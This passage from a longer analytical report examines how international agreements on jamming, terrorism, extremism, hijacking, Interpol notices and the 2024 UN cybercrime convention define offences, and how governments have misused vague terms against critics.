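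Western governments had more success with a technical rule. Hansard (1985) records that a British minister told Parliament in May 1985 that Soviet jamming of the BBC breached Article 35 of the telecommunications convention and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East-West political declaration. He based his complaint on these texts rather than the 1936 treaty, although Britain was still a party to it. The Heritage Foundation's *Escaping the Soviet Radio Trap* reports that an international board responsible for radio frequencies investigated Western complaints for about ten months and found that the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia had broken Article 35. The foundation is a conservative American think tank, not a neutral observer, but its account illustrates the advantage of a technical rule. The board could look for interference without deciding whether the BBC was telling the truth. The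 ruling did not stop the jamming, which Moscow ended in stages in 1987 and 1988 as it relaxed censorship at home.

The 1936 treaty remains in force. Russia is still a party, and Liberia joined as recently as 2005. Goldberg found that its parties rarely, if ever, invoke it, so it was not a workable agreement. It may have given jamming a little legitimacy, but the Soviet Union had jammed foreign stations for decades before ratifying it and evidently did not need a treaty to do so.

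### Terrorism without a definition

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution's orders bound every member state, including those not on the Council. States had to make terrorist acts serious crimes, freeze the money of people who commit them, and help each other's investigations. The Council also urged states not to refuse to extradite alleged terrorists on the basis of claims that their acts were politically motivated. This weakened a traditional protection for dissidents, and the resolution did not define a terrorist act.

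Agreeing on a definition of terrorism would have taken years. India had proposed a comprehensive UN convention on terrorism in 1996, and delegates had largely agreed on the central offence of killing or seriously injuring people to intimidate a population or coerce a government, but they could not agree on the exceptions. Many members of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted to exempt people fighting foreign occupation, particularly Palestinians. Other states refused, and the two sides also argued about how to treat acts by national armies. The convention remains unfinished.

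The Council got a unanimous vote and quick results by leaving "terrorism" undefined. Every member state eventually reported to the Council's new Counter-Terrorism Committee on its efforts to comply. Only four states had ratified a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing before the attacks, and more than 130 had by the end of 2005. In *In the Name of Security* (2012), Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that had passed new or revised counterterrorism laws since 2001.

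But each government decided for itself whom the laws would cover. Ethiopia's Anti-Terrorism Proclamation of 2009 allowed prison sentences of 10 to 20 years for publishing a statement that people were likely to understand as encouraging terrorism. The preamble listed enforcing UN and African Union agreements as one of the law's purposes. In 2012 a court used the law to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison. He had criticised arrests made under it. Saudi regulations issued in March 2014 treated the promotion of atheism as terrorism. Uganda passed a terrorism law in 2002, and in 2005 military prosecutors charged Kizza Besigye, the main opposition leader, with terrorism shortly before an election.

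The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argued in *The Migration of Anti-Constitutional Ideas* (2006) that the resolution helped national leaders gain powers that their constitutions might otherwise have blocked, and that because it did not define terrorism, they could use those powers against their own enemies. In *Exporting the Patriot Act?* (2007), the political scientist Beth Whitaker found that some governments in developing countries had used antiterrorism laws, many of them passed under American pressure, against political opponents. In Kenya, where critics could organise more freely, Muslim and human rights groups helped stop a bill published in 2003, and parliament did not pass a terrorism law until 2012.

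The UN's own monitors reached similar conclusions. Martin Scheinin, the first UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, warned in his first report that calls to fight terrorism without defining it could leave each state to choose its own definition. In 2010 he recommended that the Security Council replace resolution 1373. A later rapporteur, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, reported in 2019 that 66% of the relevant complaints the office had sent to governments since 2005 concerned the use of security measures against civil society. The office writes mainly about cases that victims and campaigners bring to it, so this figure does not mean that two-thirds of all terrorism cases were abusive.

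Some of these governments did not need the resolution to be repressive. Ethiopia had already jailed Eskinder for 17 months after the 2005 election, before its terrorism law existed, and Egypt had had a broad terrorism law since 1992. The resolution probably contributed by making such laws easier to pass and to defend abroad. The preamble to Ethiopia's law is a fairly clear sign that the resolution helped legitimize it, because the government presented a law that it used against journalists as fulfilling an international duty.

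The label has caused trouble between democracies too. Under the European arrest warrant, EU courts skip the dual criminality test for 32 categories of crime, including terrorism, if the maximum sentence in the requesting country is at least three years. Spain used such a warrant to seek the rapper Valtònyc, who had fled to Belgium after a Spanish court convicted him of glorifying terrorism and insulting the king in his lyrics. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an older maximum sentence of under three years applied, so the Belgian judges could ask whether his songs were also a crime in Belgium. The judges decided that the songs were not, and refused to hand him over.

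### A narrower wording in 2004

The Council did come close to a definition three years after resolution 1373. In September 2004 militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people died. Resolution 1566, which Russia proposed and the Council adopted unanimously the following month, describes acts that states may never justify on political or religious grounds. The description has three parts:

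- The person intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages.
- The purpose is to terrorise people, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something.
- The act is already an offence under one of the international treaties on terrorism.

Under Scheinin's reading, an act must meet all three conditions, and Eskinder's articles would not meet the first. It would be hard to use a law with this wording against a journalist, though it could still cover people who plan bombings.

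The resolution called on states to prevent and punish such acts, but did not order them to rewrite their laws. It also left the undefined duty of 2001 in place, so the governments that had most abused the broad version had no reason to switch to the narrow one. China and Russia both voted for the narrow description, so authoritarian and democratic states can agree on precise words about violence, but getting those words into national law is a separate problem.

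### Terrorism, separatism and extremism

China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan signed the Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism in June 2001, three months before the September 11 attacks. It was a founding document of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which has since grown to ten members, including India, Pakistan and Iran.

The convention's definition of terrorism closely follows the 1999 UN treaty on terrorist financing, with additions such as major damage to facilities and an aim of violating public security. It defines separatism as a violent attempt to break up a state or take part of its territory, and extremism as seizing or keeping power by force, changing a state's constitutional order by force, or violently attacking public security. On paper, these definitions exclude peaceful campaigns for independence and religious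 pamphlets.

National practice has gone much further. Russia's law on extremism covers the incitement of religious or social "discord" and does not always require violence. Russian courts used it to ban the Jehovah's Witnesses, who are pacifists, in 2017 and the organisations of opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2021. Russia also proposed an extremism offence in the UN cybercrime talks. The SCO's members have loosened their common definition as well. Their 2017 convention on extremism covers ideology as well as practice, and refers to settling conflicts by violent "and other unconstitutional actions".

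The members had already weakened dual criminality, the main protection against these differences. A 2005 SCO document on cooperation commits them to recognise each other's terrorist, separatist and extremist cases even if their own law has no matching crime. In effect, this removes that protection for the offences on which governments disagree most. The organisation also runs a shared database of suspects, which Scheinin criticised in 2009 for lacking meaningful oversight.

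The case of Huseyincan Celil, a Uyghur activist from China who had become a Canadian citizen, suggests what such cooperation can do. Uzbekistan arrested him in 2006 and sent him to China, where a court sentenced him to life in prison the next year on charges of separatism and terrorism. China refused to let Canadian diplomats see him. Uzbekistan might have handed him over without any SCO agreement, since its government was already close to China's. But the agreement gave the two governments shared terms for describing the transfer and provided no independent body to which he could appeal.

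### Treaties that name one act

Long before 2001, governments were making treaties on terrorist methods without defining terrorism. The Hague Convention of 1970 makes it an offence to seize or take control of an aircraft in flight by force or threat, and it does not use the word "terrorism". The offence does not depend on the hijacker's motive, so two states can both apply the treaty even if one calls him a terrorist and the other a freedom fighter.

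The treaty also requires a country that finds a hijacker on its territory either to extradite him or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. A government that distrusts the courts of the hijacker's home country can therefore keep him, as long as its own prosecutors treat the case as they would any other serious crime. More than 180 states have joined, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Later treaties apply a similar rule to bombs on aircraft, hostage-taking and attacks on diplomats.

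Even countries without diplomatic relations have made such agreements. Hijackers tried to seize more than 80 aircraft around the world in 1969, and many of those in the United States demanded to go to Cuba. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to return or punish hijackers. Each could make an exception for a hijacker who was fleeing political persecution and in real danger of death, if he had not harmed anyone or demanded money. American hijackings fell steeply that year, though not only because of the agreement, since American airports had begun screening every passenger in January. Cuba cancelled the agreement after a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner in October 1976, killing all 73 people aboard. It blamed the United States for the attack.

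Precise treaties can also fail when a government is protecting its own agents. After the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, Libya refused to hand over two suspects. It argued that a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage entitled it to try them at home. Britain and the United States did not trust a Libyan trial of Libyan intelligence officers, and they got the Security Council to impose sanctions. Libya surrendered the men in 1999 for trial in the Netherlands by Scottish judges, who convicted one of them. All three governments agreed that blowing up an airliner was a crime, but they disagreed about who should try the suspects.

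### Interpol's ban on political cases

Interpol passes messages and requests between the police forces of 196 member countries but has no power to arrest anyone. Its best-known tool is the *red notice*, a request to police worldwide to find a wanted person and, if local law allows, arrest them while the requesting country seeks extradition. Each country decides how much weight to give a notice. The United States does not treat one as sufficient grounds for an arrest, while some countries detain people based on a notice alone.

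Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids the organisation to engage in activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. Members adopted an early version in 1948, and its first serious test came in 1950, when communist Czechoslovakia used Interpol to pursue refugees who had escaped to West Germany on hijacked airliners. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, pulled the bureau out of Interpol that year. The hunt was for both hijackers and refugees, and cases like it are still the hardest for Interpol to classify.

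Interpol decides whether a case is political with a predominance test, which it developed over several decades in resolutions and internal practice. It treats treason and espionage as political by nature. In mixed cases, staff judge whether the ordinary or the political element is stronger by looking at the offence, the suspect's position, the general context, the views of other countries and the effect on Interpol's neutrality. If a man killed a bystander with a bomb, they would normally treat the case as ordinary crime even if he belonged to a banned party. If a country wanted him only for belonging to the party, Interpol should refuse the notice. "Political" is as vague as "terrorism", but staff apply it case by case and build up a record of decisions.

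A national police bureau submits each request with a summary of the facts and details of the arrest warrant. The crime must be serious and must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least two years. Since 2016 a task force of lawyers, police officers and other staff at Interpol's headquarters in Lyon has checked requests before Interpol publishes them as notices. People who believe that Interpol holds improper data on them can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, whose members are independent of the headquarters. Reforms that took effect in 2017 made the commission's decisions binding on Interpol and gave it nine months to decide most requests to delete data. Interpol has also had a policy since 2015 of not keeping notices against recognised refugees if the country they fled requested them.

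Governments have gotten political cases past Interpol's checks by charging critics with ordinary crimes, and reviewers in Lyon have little information beyond what the requesting country sends. Russia has repeatedly sought Bill Browder, an investor who campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials, on tax and fraud charges. Interpol refused in 2013 because it judged the case predominantly political. China accused Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur leader living in Germany, of terrorism, and Interpol did not delete its notice on him until 2018, after he had faced trouble at borders for many years.

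Interpol may also delete a notice too late to prevent an arrest. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer from Bahrain with refugee status in Australia, when he arrived in Bangkok. Bahrain had obtained a red notice over his conviction for vandalising a police station. Interpol withdrew it within days because he was a refugee, but Thailand held him until February 2019. In July 2021 Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur whom China wanted for terrorism. Interpol cancelled its notice the next month, but a Moroccan court still approved his extradition. He spent more than three years in prison before Morocco let him go to the United States in 2025.

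Interpol published about 1,400 new red notices in 2001 and more than 13,000 in 2018, and has published more than 10,000 every year since. It refuses or cancels more than a thousand notices and similar requests a year. This is evidence that the screening has some effect, but the number is a poor measure of abuse. It includes requests with missing documents or prison sentences that were too short, and only some of the cases breached Article 3. It also leaves out political cases that nobody spotted, and critics cannot complain about a notice they do not know exists.

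Members can also bypass the review. A national bureau can send a wanted-person message, called a *diffusion*, directly to other countries, so police may see it before anyone at Interpol's headquarters in Lyon has checked it. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol decided that Russia would have to submit its diffusions to headquarters first. Governments can also report a critic's passport as lost or stolen, and the entry in Interpol's database may be enough to stop the holder at an airport. Turkey was accused of doing this after the failed coup of 2016.

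### Who applies the definition

Precise wording helped in some of these cases but was not enough. The SCO's 2001 convention limits extremism to violence, but this did not protect the Jehovah's Witnesses. Interpol applies one of the vaguest words in international law and still turns down requests from some of its most powerful members. Much of the difference comes from who applies the words. Under resolution 1373 and in the SCO, the government that wants someone punished also decides whether the definition fits, while at Interpol somebody else decides. Who decides matters less for hijacking, because there is little to interpret when an aircraft has been seized.

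The effect of a vague word also depends on whether it requires states to act or stops them from acting. In resolution 1373, "terrorism" triggers duties to punish suspects, freeze their money and help foreign investigators, so a government that reads the word broadly gains power. In Interpol's constitution, "political" stops cooperation, so a broad reading means that police share less. A real criminal may stay free for longer as a result, but no government gains a new way to jail critics.

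Authoritarian governments may tolerate an outside judge on speech if it comes with a service that they use every day. The Soviet bloc refused one when it joined the broadcasting treaty, and it lost nothing by refusing, because the treaty offered little that it wanted. Russia and China have put up with Interpol's refusals, sometimes angrily, and have remained members, probably because their police want access to the network. Interpol is only one organisation, though, so the evidence is thin.

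Most treaties on extradition and evidence have no central reviewer, so the state that receives a request checks it, as it will under the grounds for refusal in the UN cybercrime convention. Protection therefore depends on that state's courts and its willingness to offend the other government. Belgian judges refused Spain's request for Valtònyc, while Uzbekistan sent Celil to China.

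## The UN cybercrime convention: which offences were agreed and which were dropped

The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires its parties to outlaw 11 offences, mainly hacking, online fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Russia had asked for about twice as many, including extremism and incitement to subversion, and China had wanted to outlaw spreading false information. Negotiators reached agreement by leaving those proposals out and promising to discuss further offences later.

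### What Russia and China mean by information security

American and European officials usually talk about cybersecurity, which means protecting computers, networks and data from attack. Russian and Chinese officials prefer "information security", which also includes protecting the state against harmful information. A video mocking a president may reach millions of people without threatening cybersecurity, because the network is working normally, but a government may still see it as a threat to information security.

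Russia's first information security doctrine, which Vladimir Putin signed in September 2000, aimed in part to prevent "illegal informational and psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society", according to an October 2025 article in the online journal Just Security. In 2009 Russia, China and the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed an agreement treating information that "distorts the perception of the political system" as a threat.

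China's government has promoted a related idea, cyber sovereignty, since at least 2010. *Back to the territorial state* (Sukumar and Basu, 2024) explains that under this idea, each state controls online information and activity on its territory and other states do not interfere. China enforces this largely through a central filtering system, the Great Firewall, while Russia relies more on laws and regulations. Both governments believe the state should decide what information reaches its citizens.

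Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, calls Russia the largest source of cybercrime in the world in a *Just Security* article. He argues that Russia wanted a cybercrime treaty to spread its model of information security rather than to catch hackers. He points out that Russia helped to draft the Budapest Convention between 1997 and 2001 but never signed it. Russian officials said that Article 32, which lets police obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government, violated national sovereignty. Seger replies that justice and interior ministers from the G8 countries had already agreed on that provision at a meeting in Moscow in 1999.

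Russia's statement supports part of Seger's account. Russia (2024) told delegates at the last round of talks that they were close to producing "the first-ever international treaty on information security", and said that the agreement would help countries overcome their "neo-colonial dependence" on foreign technology. But Seger is not neutral, since he spent years promoting the rival treaty. His account also does not explain why so many other governments supported Russia.

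### The first draft and the vote of 2019

Russia presented its first text, the *Draft United Nations Convention on Cooperation in Combating Information Crimes*, in Vienna in 2017. It contained 13 offences, most of them technical, such as unauthorised access, malware, phishing and spam. None covered extremism or subversion. Apart from child pornography, the offence closest to regulating speech was publishing another country's marked state secrets, which could have applied to newspapers that printed leaked documents.

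The 2017 text also covered ordinary crimes, and would have required states to punish people who used computers to commit acts that were already offences under a list of named treaties. This was an odd first proposal if Russia's main aim had always been to control speech. Russia may have kept the draft modest to attract support, or its ambitions may have grown.

In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to write a "comprehensive" convention. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, reports in its explainer *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* that the countries voting against were mainly Western, including the EU's members, the United States, Canada, Britain and Japan. Critics feared that the new treaty would weaken the Budapest Convention and become a tool for controlling information.

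Iran, China, North Korea and Syria supported Russia, but so did many governments with other reasons. Bannelier notes that more than 40 states sponsored the resolution, including India and several African countries. China complained that nobody had consulted it on the Budapest Convention, and most developing countries in Asia and Africa had never joined. For them the vote was partly about who writes international rules.

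The countries that lost the 2019 vote then joined the talks. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted working rules, based on proposals from both Russia and the United States, that required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions if the committee could not reach consensus. Russia's side had won 57% of the 2019 vote, excluding abstentions, so the same coalition would have been too small to add an offence to the treaty.

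### From 23 offences to 29

Russia submitted a much longer draft in mid-2021, with 23 offences according to *Proposal of United Nations Convention*, a comment from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. The new offences included incitement to subversive or armed activity, extremism, terrorism, justifying genocide, encouraging suicide, trafficking in drugs and arms, and using digital information to mislead people. The comment warns that extremism and subversion could cover political statements, because Russia and China understood these words differently from Western countries. It also notes that the draft had no offence of interfering in foreign elections by computer.

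Negotiations began in New York on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's delegate called for a treaty based on sovereignty and non-interference, which many other delegates found cynical. The war reduced Russia's influence, but China and several other governments still wanted the treaty to cover a long list of crimes.

The committee's chair, the Algerian diplomat Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, combined the proposals into one text in November 2022. The United Nations' *Consolidated negotiating document on the general provisions and the provisions on criminalization* (2022) had 29 offences, four of which dealt directly with political speech:

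- **Subversion.** States would have to punish online calls for "subversive or armed activities directed towards the violent overthrow" of another state's regime.
- **Extremism.** The offence covered material calling for "illegal acts motivated by political, ideological, social, racial, ethnic or religious hatred". It also covered justifying such acts and giving people access to the material.
- **Genocide.** People could not deny, approve or justify the crimes that the Nuremberg tribunal had established after the Second World War.
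- **Terrorism.** The article did not define terrorism, and it included "the spreading of strife, sedition, hatred or racism".

The subversion article was narrower than its name suggests, because it covered only calls for violent overthrow. But it protected only foreign regimes, so its main targets would have been exiles and people abroad. Germany, for example, would have had to prosecute a Russian in Berlin who called for an armed uprising against Putin.

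The extremism article was much broader because it covered illegal acts that were not violent. In many countries it is illegal to hold a demonstration without a permit, so a prosecutor who believed that the organisers hated the government could have charged anyone who shared the invitation, and perhaps the platform that carried it.

Western states and others opposed these articles when the committee met in Vienna in January 2023. They objected that the terms had no agreed definitions and that other treaties already covered many of the other proposed crimes, such as drug trafficking. Within days the committee moved the speech offences from its main debate to informal groups.

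### China's offence of spreading false information

China proposed its own speech offence in the second week of the same meeting. It would have required every party to punish people who intentionally and unlawfully spread "false information that could result in serious social disorder", including information about natural and man-made disasters. The Record published the wording in *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'*.

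The article covered information that "could" cause disorder, even if none occurred. It did not clearly require the person to know the information was false, so an honest mistake about the number of people killed in an earthquake might have been an offence. The fake bank video would have been an offence even if its maker had nothing to gain from it.

China's own practice showed the risk. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new SARS-like illness. They accused him of making false statements that had seriously disturbed social order. The illness was Covid-19, and Li died of it the following month. The authorities later withdrew the reprimand.

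About a dozen states and the EU, speaking for its 27 members, opposed China's proposed article on false information. Britain said the treaty's offences should not undermine freedom of expression. Bannelier thought China was probably testing how others would react. She acknowledged that false information is a problem for every state, but said even the EU had chosen a voluntary code for platforms in 2022 because it worried that binding rules would lead them to remove too much. The chair's next draft did not include the proposed offence.

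### Down to 11

The United Nations' *Draft text of the convention* (2023), which the chair issued in May, contained 11 offences. She said she had tried to include what seemed acceptable to the largest number of delegations. This approach removed every political speech offence at once and left Russia to win support for restoring them.

Russia tried to restore several of the deleted offences later that year. Sukumar and Basu found that China reintroduced only crimes against public safety, online drug trafficking and money laundering, and they suggest that it preferred a limited treaty to none. China has far more at stake than Russia in the global digital economy, so it had more reason to avoid a breakdown in the talks. In August 2023, negotiators also discussed an article on incitement to violence, according to a United Nations (2023) working text, but it did not make the final list either.

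In early 2024 Russia argued that the convention had to cover most crimes involving computers because the committee's mandate called for it to be "comprehensive". Its delegates submitted definitions of the word from the Oxford and Collins dictionaries, then offered to replace the disputed articles with a single one. The text, which Bannelier and Lostri reproduce, would have required states to criminalise terrorism, extremism, "incitement to subversive or armed activities" and about ten other kinds of conduct when committed using computers.

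Russia presented this as a compromise, but it was vaguer than the articles it replaced. The earlier subversion offence required a call for violent overthrow, whereas the new article defined nothing. Opponents wanted a short list of well-defined crimes. They argued that catch-all provisions would make the treaty's scope unclear and undermine the trust that police need to work together.

Russia's strongest argument concerned terrorism. In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow. Russia (2024) told the committee that the attackers had used information technology to prepare the massacre, and that there was no universal legal mechanism for cooperating to prevent such attacks. Police do need foreign help in these cases, but a new offence probably would not have provided it. The United States had warned Russia about a planned attack two weeks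 earlier, and Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as blackmail three days before it happened. Murder is a crime everywhere, so the two governments did not need to agree on a definition of extremism to exchange evidence about the attack.

Russia also accused Western governments of hypocrisy for refusing to cooperate on "information crimes". Its delegation said that the 2021 draft reflected laws already in force in most states, including those that opposed a longer list. There is some truth in this. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, and EU law requires member states to punish public incitement to terrorism, yet these governments would not accept similar offences in the UN treaty.

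European countries that punish Holocaust denial still had a reasonable case for refusing to include extremism offences in the treaty. German courts decide what German law on Holocaust denial covers, and people can appeal to the European Court of Human Rights. Under a UN treaty, Russia's own courts would decide what counted as extremism, as they had when they banned the Jehovah's Witnesses. The United States had another reason to refuse. Its Constitution protects much of the speech that European countries punish, so democracies could not have agreed on a list of speech offences even among themselves.

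The final text covers some of the crimes on Russia's list through other UN treaties. Under Article 4, a state that has joined another UN treaty creating an offence must ensure that the offence also applies when committed using computers. A state that has joined the UN treaty on terrorist bombings, for example, must cover bombings organised online. This resembles Russia's idea from 2017 and adds no new definition of terrorism.

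Russia also insisted on a protocol if it could not have a longer list of offences. It said Western delegations had suggested one themselves at the start of the talks, although many Western states opposed the idea in early 2024 before eventually giving way. The resolution adopting the Convention requires negotiations on a protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate", which allowed Russia and China to propose offences involving AI in 2026.

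### The argument over the title

Delegations also argued over what to call the treaty. Western governments wanted "cybercrime", while Russia wanted "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", the wording of the resolution that had started the process. The committee's drafts of 2022 and 2023 printed both phrases in square brackets.

Almost any crime can involve a phone, so Russia's phrase would have made it easier to argue that the treaty should cover drug dealing, extremism or insults to officials. "Criminal purposes" is also open-ended because each government decides what is criminal. "Cybercrime" is a loose term too, but people commonly associate it with hacking and online fraud.

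Russia had not always objected to the word "cybercrime". The UN's English-language record of Russia's *Letter dated 11 October 2017 from the Permanent Representative* (2017) describes the attached draft as a convention on combating cybercrime. In February 2024, the UN's *Further revised draft text of the convention* was headed "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime", and Russia protested that, on the last day of the session, the UN secretariat had presented the name as already decided.

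As a compromise, the treaty's title uses both terms. It begins "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime" and adds a subtitle about "certain crimes committed by means of information and communications technology systems" and the sharing of electronic evidence. The word "certain" limits the scope, which Russia had wanted to keep open. Russia still objects to the title and plans to say so when it ratifies the treaty, according to Meduza.

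The Convention does not define cybercrime. This has little effect on which offences it covers, because it lists them and does not use the term to set its scope. But in the protocol talks, Russia can cite the subtitle to argue that the treaty was always about more than hacking.

### The offences that survived

Eight of the 11 offences have counterparts in the Budapest Convention. The negotiators dropped that treaty's copyright infringement offence and added grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering. Seger considers the result a success for the Budapest model, while Russia complained that the text repeated an "outdated" treaty. Both trace most of the text to the Budapest Convention.

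#### Hacking

The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) contains the final text, in which five articles deal with attacks on computers and data:

- **Illegal access** (Article 7) means entering a computer system without the right to do so. A state may decide to punish it only if the intruder got past a security measure or had a dishonest purpose.
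- **Illegal interception** (Article 8) means using technical means to capture private transmissions, such as someone's emails in transit.
- **Interference with data** (Article 9) includes deleting, altering or damaging files. A state may require serious harm.
- **Interference with a system** (Article 10) means seriously hindering its operation, for example by flooding a hospital's website with traffic until it stops working.
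- **Misuse of devices** (Article 11) covers making, selling or possessing hacking tools or stolen passwords with the intent to commit one of the other four crimes. It does not apply to authorised security testing.

Every delegation accepted that the treaty should cover crimes such as hacking. Hackers steal from companies and disrupt public services in autocracies as well as democracies, and proving a break-in does not involve judging speech. Police had also worked with similar definitions under the Budapest Convention for two decades.

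States disagreed about spying. Russia proposed a separate offence of interfering with critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind services such as power and transport. The offence would have covered copying information as well as destroying it. China proposed that states should not bypass security measures to collect data stored in other countries. Sukumar and Basu see these proposals as attempts to constrain Western intelligence agencies. Neither is in the final list of offences. Negotiators also dropped an earlier clause allowing heavier penalties for obtaining confidential government information, which could have affected whistle-blowers. Agreement on hacking was probably easier because the treaty does not restrict governments' own operations.

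#### Forgery, fraud and money laundering

Article 12 prohibits making false electronic data, such as a fake contract or land record, with the intent that people treat it as genuine for legal purposes. Without the legal-purpose requirement, the article could have covered most deepfakes. A fake video of a politician is false data, but it is not normally meant to serve as a legal document.

Article 13 covers theft and fraud. The offender must cause someone to lose property and intend to make a dishonest gain. The May 2023 draft covered only fraud committed by tampering with data or systems. The final version also covers deceiving a person through a computer, so it applies to a scammer who persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings.

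It could also apply to the maker of the fake bank video if he had bet against the bank's shares. If he only wanted to frighten depositors, no article clearly covers him. China's proposal would have covered this case, but also a great deal of other speech.

Fraud was fairly easy to agree on because the loss is measurable and governments of every kind want to recover stolen money. That also helps explain why the convention includes laundering the proceeds of crime, an offence that UN treaties on drugs, organised crime and corruption already covered.

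#### Child sexual abuse material and grooming

Article 14 prohibits producing, sharing, seeking or possessing child sexual abuse material through computers. It is the Convention's clearest case of a content-related offence that both democracies and autocracies accepted. Most countries, including China, Russia and the United States, had already joined a 2000 UN protocol that requires them to outlaw child pornography. The rule is also meant to protect particular children, and enforcing it gives a government little power over its critics.

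States still argued about exceptions. On 8 August 2024, before the committee approved the text, Iran demanded votes on several parts of it. One vote was on whether to delete the words "without right", which mean that someone with a lawful reason to handle the material, such as a police officer or court expert, does not commit the crime. Opponents probably disliked the implication that anyone could have a right to it. China and Russia were among the 44 states that voted to delete the words, but 98 voted to keep them.

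The closest vote concerned a paragraph that lets states limit the offence on child sexual abuse material to images of existing children, or to visual material. Without it, the United States might have had to criminalise drawings and written stories that its Constitution may protect. A proposal to delete the paragraph failed by 51 votes to 94, with 10 abstentions. Ghana, Botswana and South Africa, all democracies, voted with Russia and China to delete it, while authoritarian Kazakhstan voted with the United States to keep it. Attitudes to sexual morality and the protection of children seem to have mattered more here than the type of government.

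The Convention does not settle whether AI-generated pictures of invented children are illegal, so police in a country that allows them could refuse to help police in a country that bans them.

States also disagreed over how to treat teenagers who take sexual pictures of themselves. The May 2023 draft said that states "shall take steps" to avoid treating them as criminals, but the final text says only that states "may" do so. It also lets states exempt images that people make and keep privately, with everyone's consent, if the conduct shown is legal. Russia complained that some countries had tried to hinder the fight against child pornography by arguing over these limits.

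Article 15 covers grooming, which means communicating with a child online, or making arrangements, in order to commit a sexual offence. States may require some further act, such as travelling to a meeting, before they punish it. They may also apply the article when the "child" is really an undercover police officer.

#### Intimate images

Article 16 prohibits sharing a sexual image of an adult without that person's consent. Governments could agree on it because a court has to decide whether the person shown consented, not whether the image offends public morals or harms the state. A state may require proof that the person who shared the image intended to cause harm.

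Iran and its supporters again tried to delete "without right" and lost by 38 votes to 99. They also tried to delete a paragraph that lets states extend the article to people under 18 who are old enough to consent to sex under national law. Where the age of consent is 16, for instance, a court could find that a 17-year-old's former boyfriend had shared an intimate image without consent. Critics may have seen the paragraph as treating sexual pictures of minors as acceptable, although it excludes images of abuse or exploitation. The attempt to delete it failed by 34 votes to 99. Russia voted for both deletions and China abstained on both.

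The article may not help many victims of AI-generated fakes. The 2023 draft defined an intimate image as a "visual recording or representation" of a person. The final text drops "representation" and requires the recording to have been private when it was made. An AI image of a woman who never posed for it is arguably not a recording. States can still punish such fakes under their own laws, as the United States does, but the Convention probably does not oblige them to.

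### Why the short list won

After those votes, the committee approved the treaty as a whole without a vote, and the General Assembly adopted it the same way on 24 December 2024. The states that had lost the votes on exceptions could accept the result partly because most of the exceptions are optional. For example, Iran does not have to exempt drawings from its law even if other countries do.

The list of offences is a promising agreement by the first test, because its terms are mostly precise and any option for states to choose a narrower version is written into the text. But nobody can yet know whether governments will act on it, since the Convention is not in force. Seger expects little change in how Russia treats its own hackers.

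In early 2024, Russia offered a text vague enough for every state to sign, and its opponents refused it, contrary to the pessimistic prediction that rivals would accept such a text. Many of the opponents were already parties to the Budapest Convention and would have lost little if the talks had failed. Russia had started the process and needed it to produce a treaty. The two-thirds rule also made the opponents hard to outvote.

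The convention also gives optimists little support. Negotiators agreed on precise definitions of crimes against computers, property and identifiable victims, but they reached no agreement on political speech, which they removed from the list of offences and left for the protocol. The treaty's rules on sharing electronic evidence extend beyond the listed offences to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticising the government.

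## The UN cybercrime convention: surveillance powers, shared evidence and safeguards

The Convention lists only 11 offences, but its rules on evidence apply to many more crimes. Every party must give its police a common set of powers over electronic data. It must also share electronic evidence with other parties for any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A party may refuse to help with a prosecution that it considers political, but no article expressly requires it to refuse.

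Many governments cared more about the rules on collecting and sharing electronic evidence than about the list of crimes. Walker and Oliveira (2024) concluded in *The final call*, a paper for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), that this issue drove the negotiations.

### What the police must be able to do

Suppose a scammer emails a pensioner and persuades her to transfer her savings. Several companies probably hold traces of the emails, and some may delete their records within weeks. The final text, in the Council of the EU's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires each party to give its authorities six powers that would help:

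1. They can order a company to preserve particular data for up to 90 days, so that nobody deletes the data while they seek permission to read them (Article 25). National law may allow them to renew the order.
2. If several providers carried a message, they can quickly obtain enough traffic data to identify each provider and the route (Article 26). Traffic data show a message's origin, destination, time and size, but not what it says.
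3. They can order anyone in the country to hand over stored data that the person holds or controls (Article 27). A provider that offers its services in the country must also hand over subscriber information, such as a customer's name, address and payment details.
4. They can search computers, copy or seize what they find, and remove data or make them inaccessible (Article 28). They can order anyone who knows how the system works to give them the information they reasonably need.
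5. They can collect traffic data in real time, or make a provider do it (Article 29).
6. They can intercept the content of messages in real time (Article 30).

Articles 25, 29 and 30 require states to be able to make companies keep these measures secret, so the scammer would not know that the police were reading his emails.

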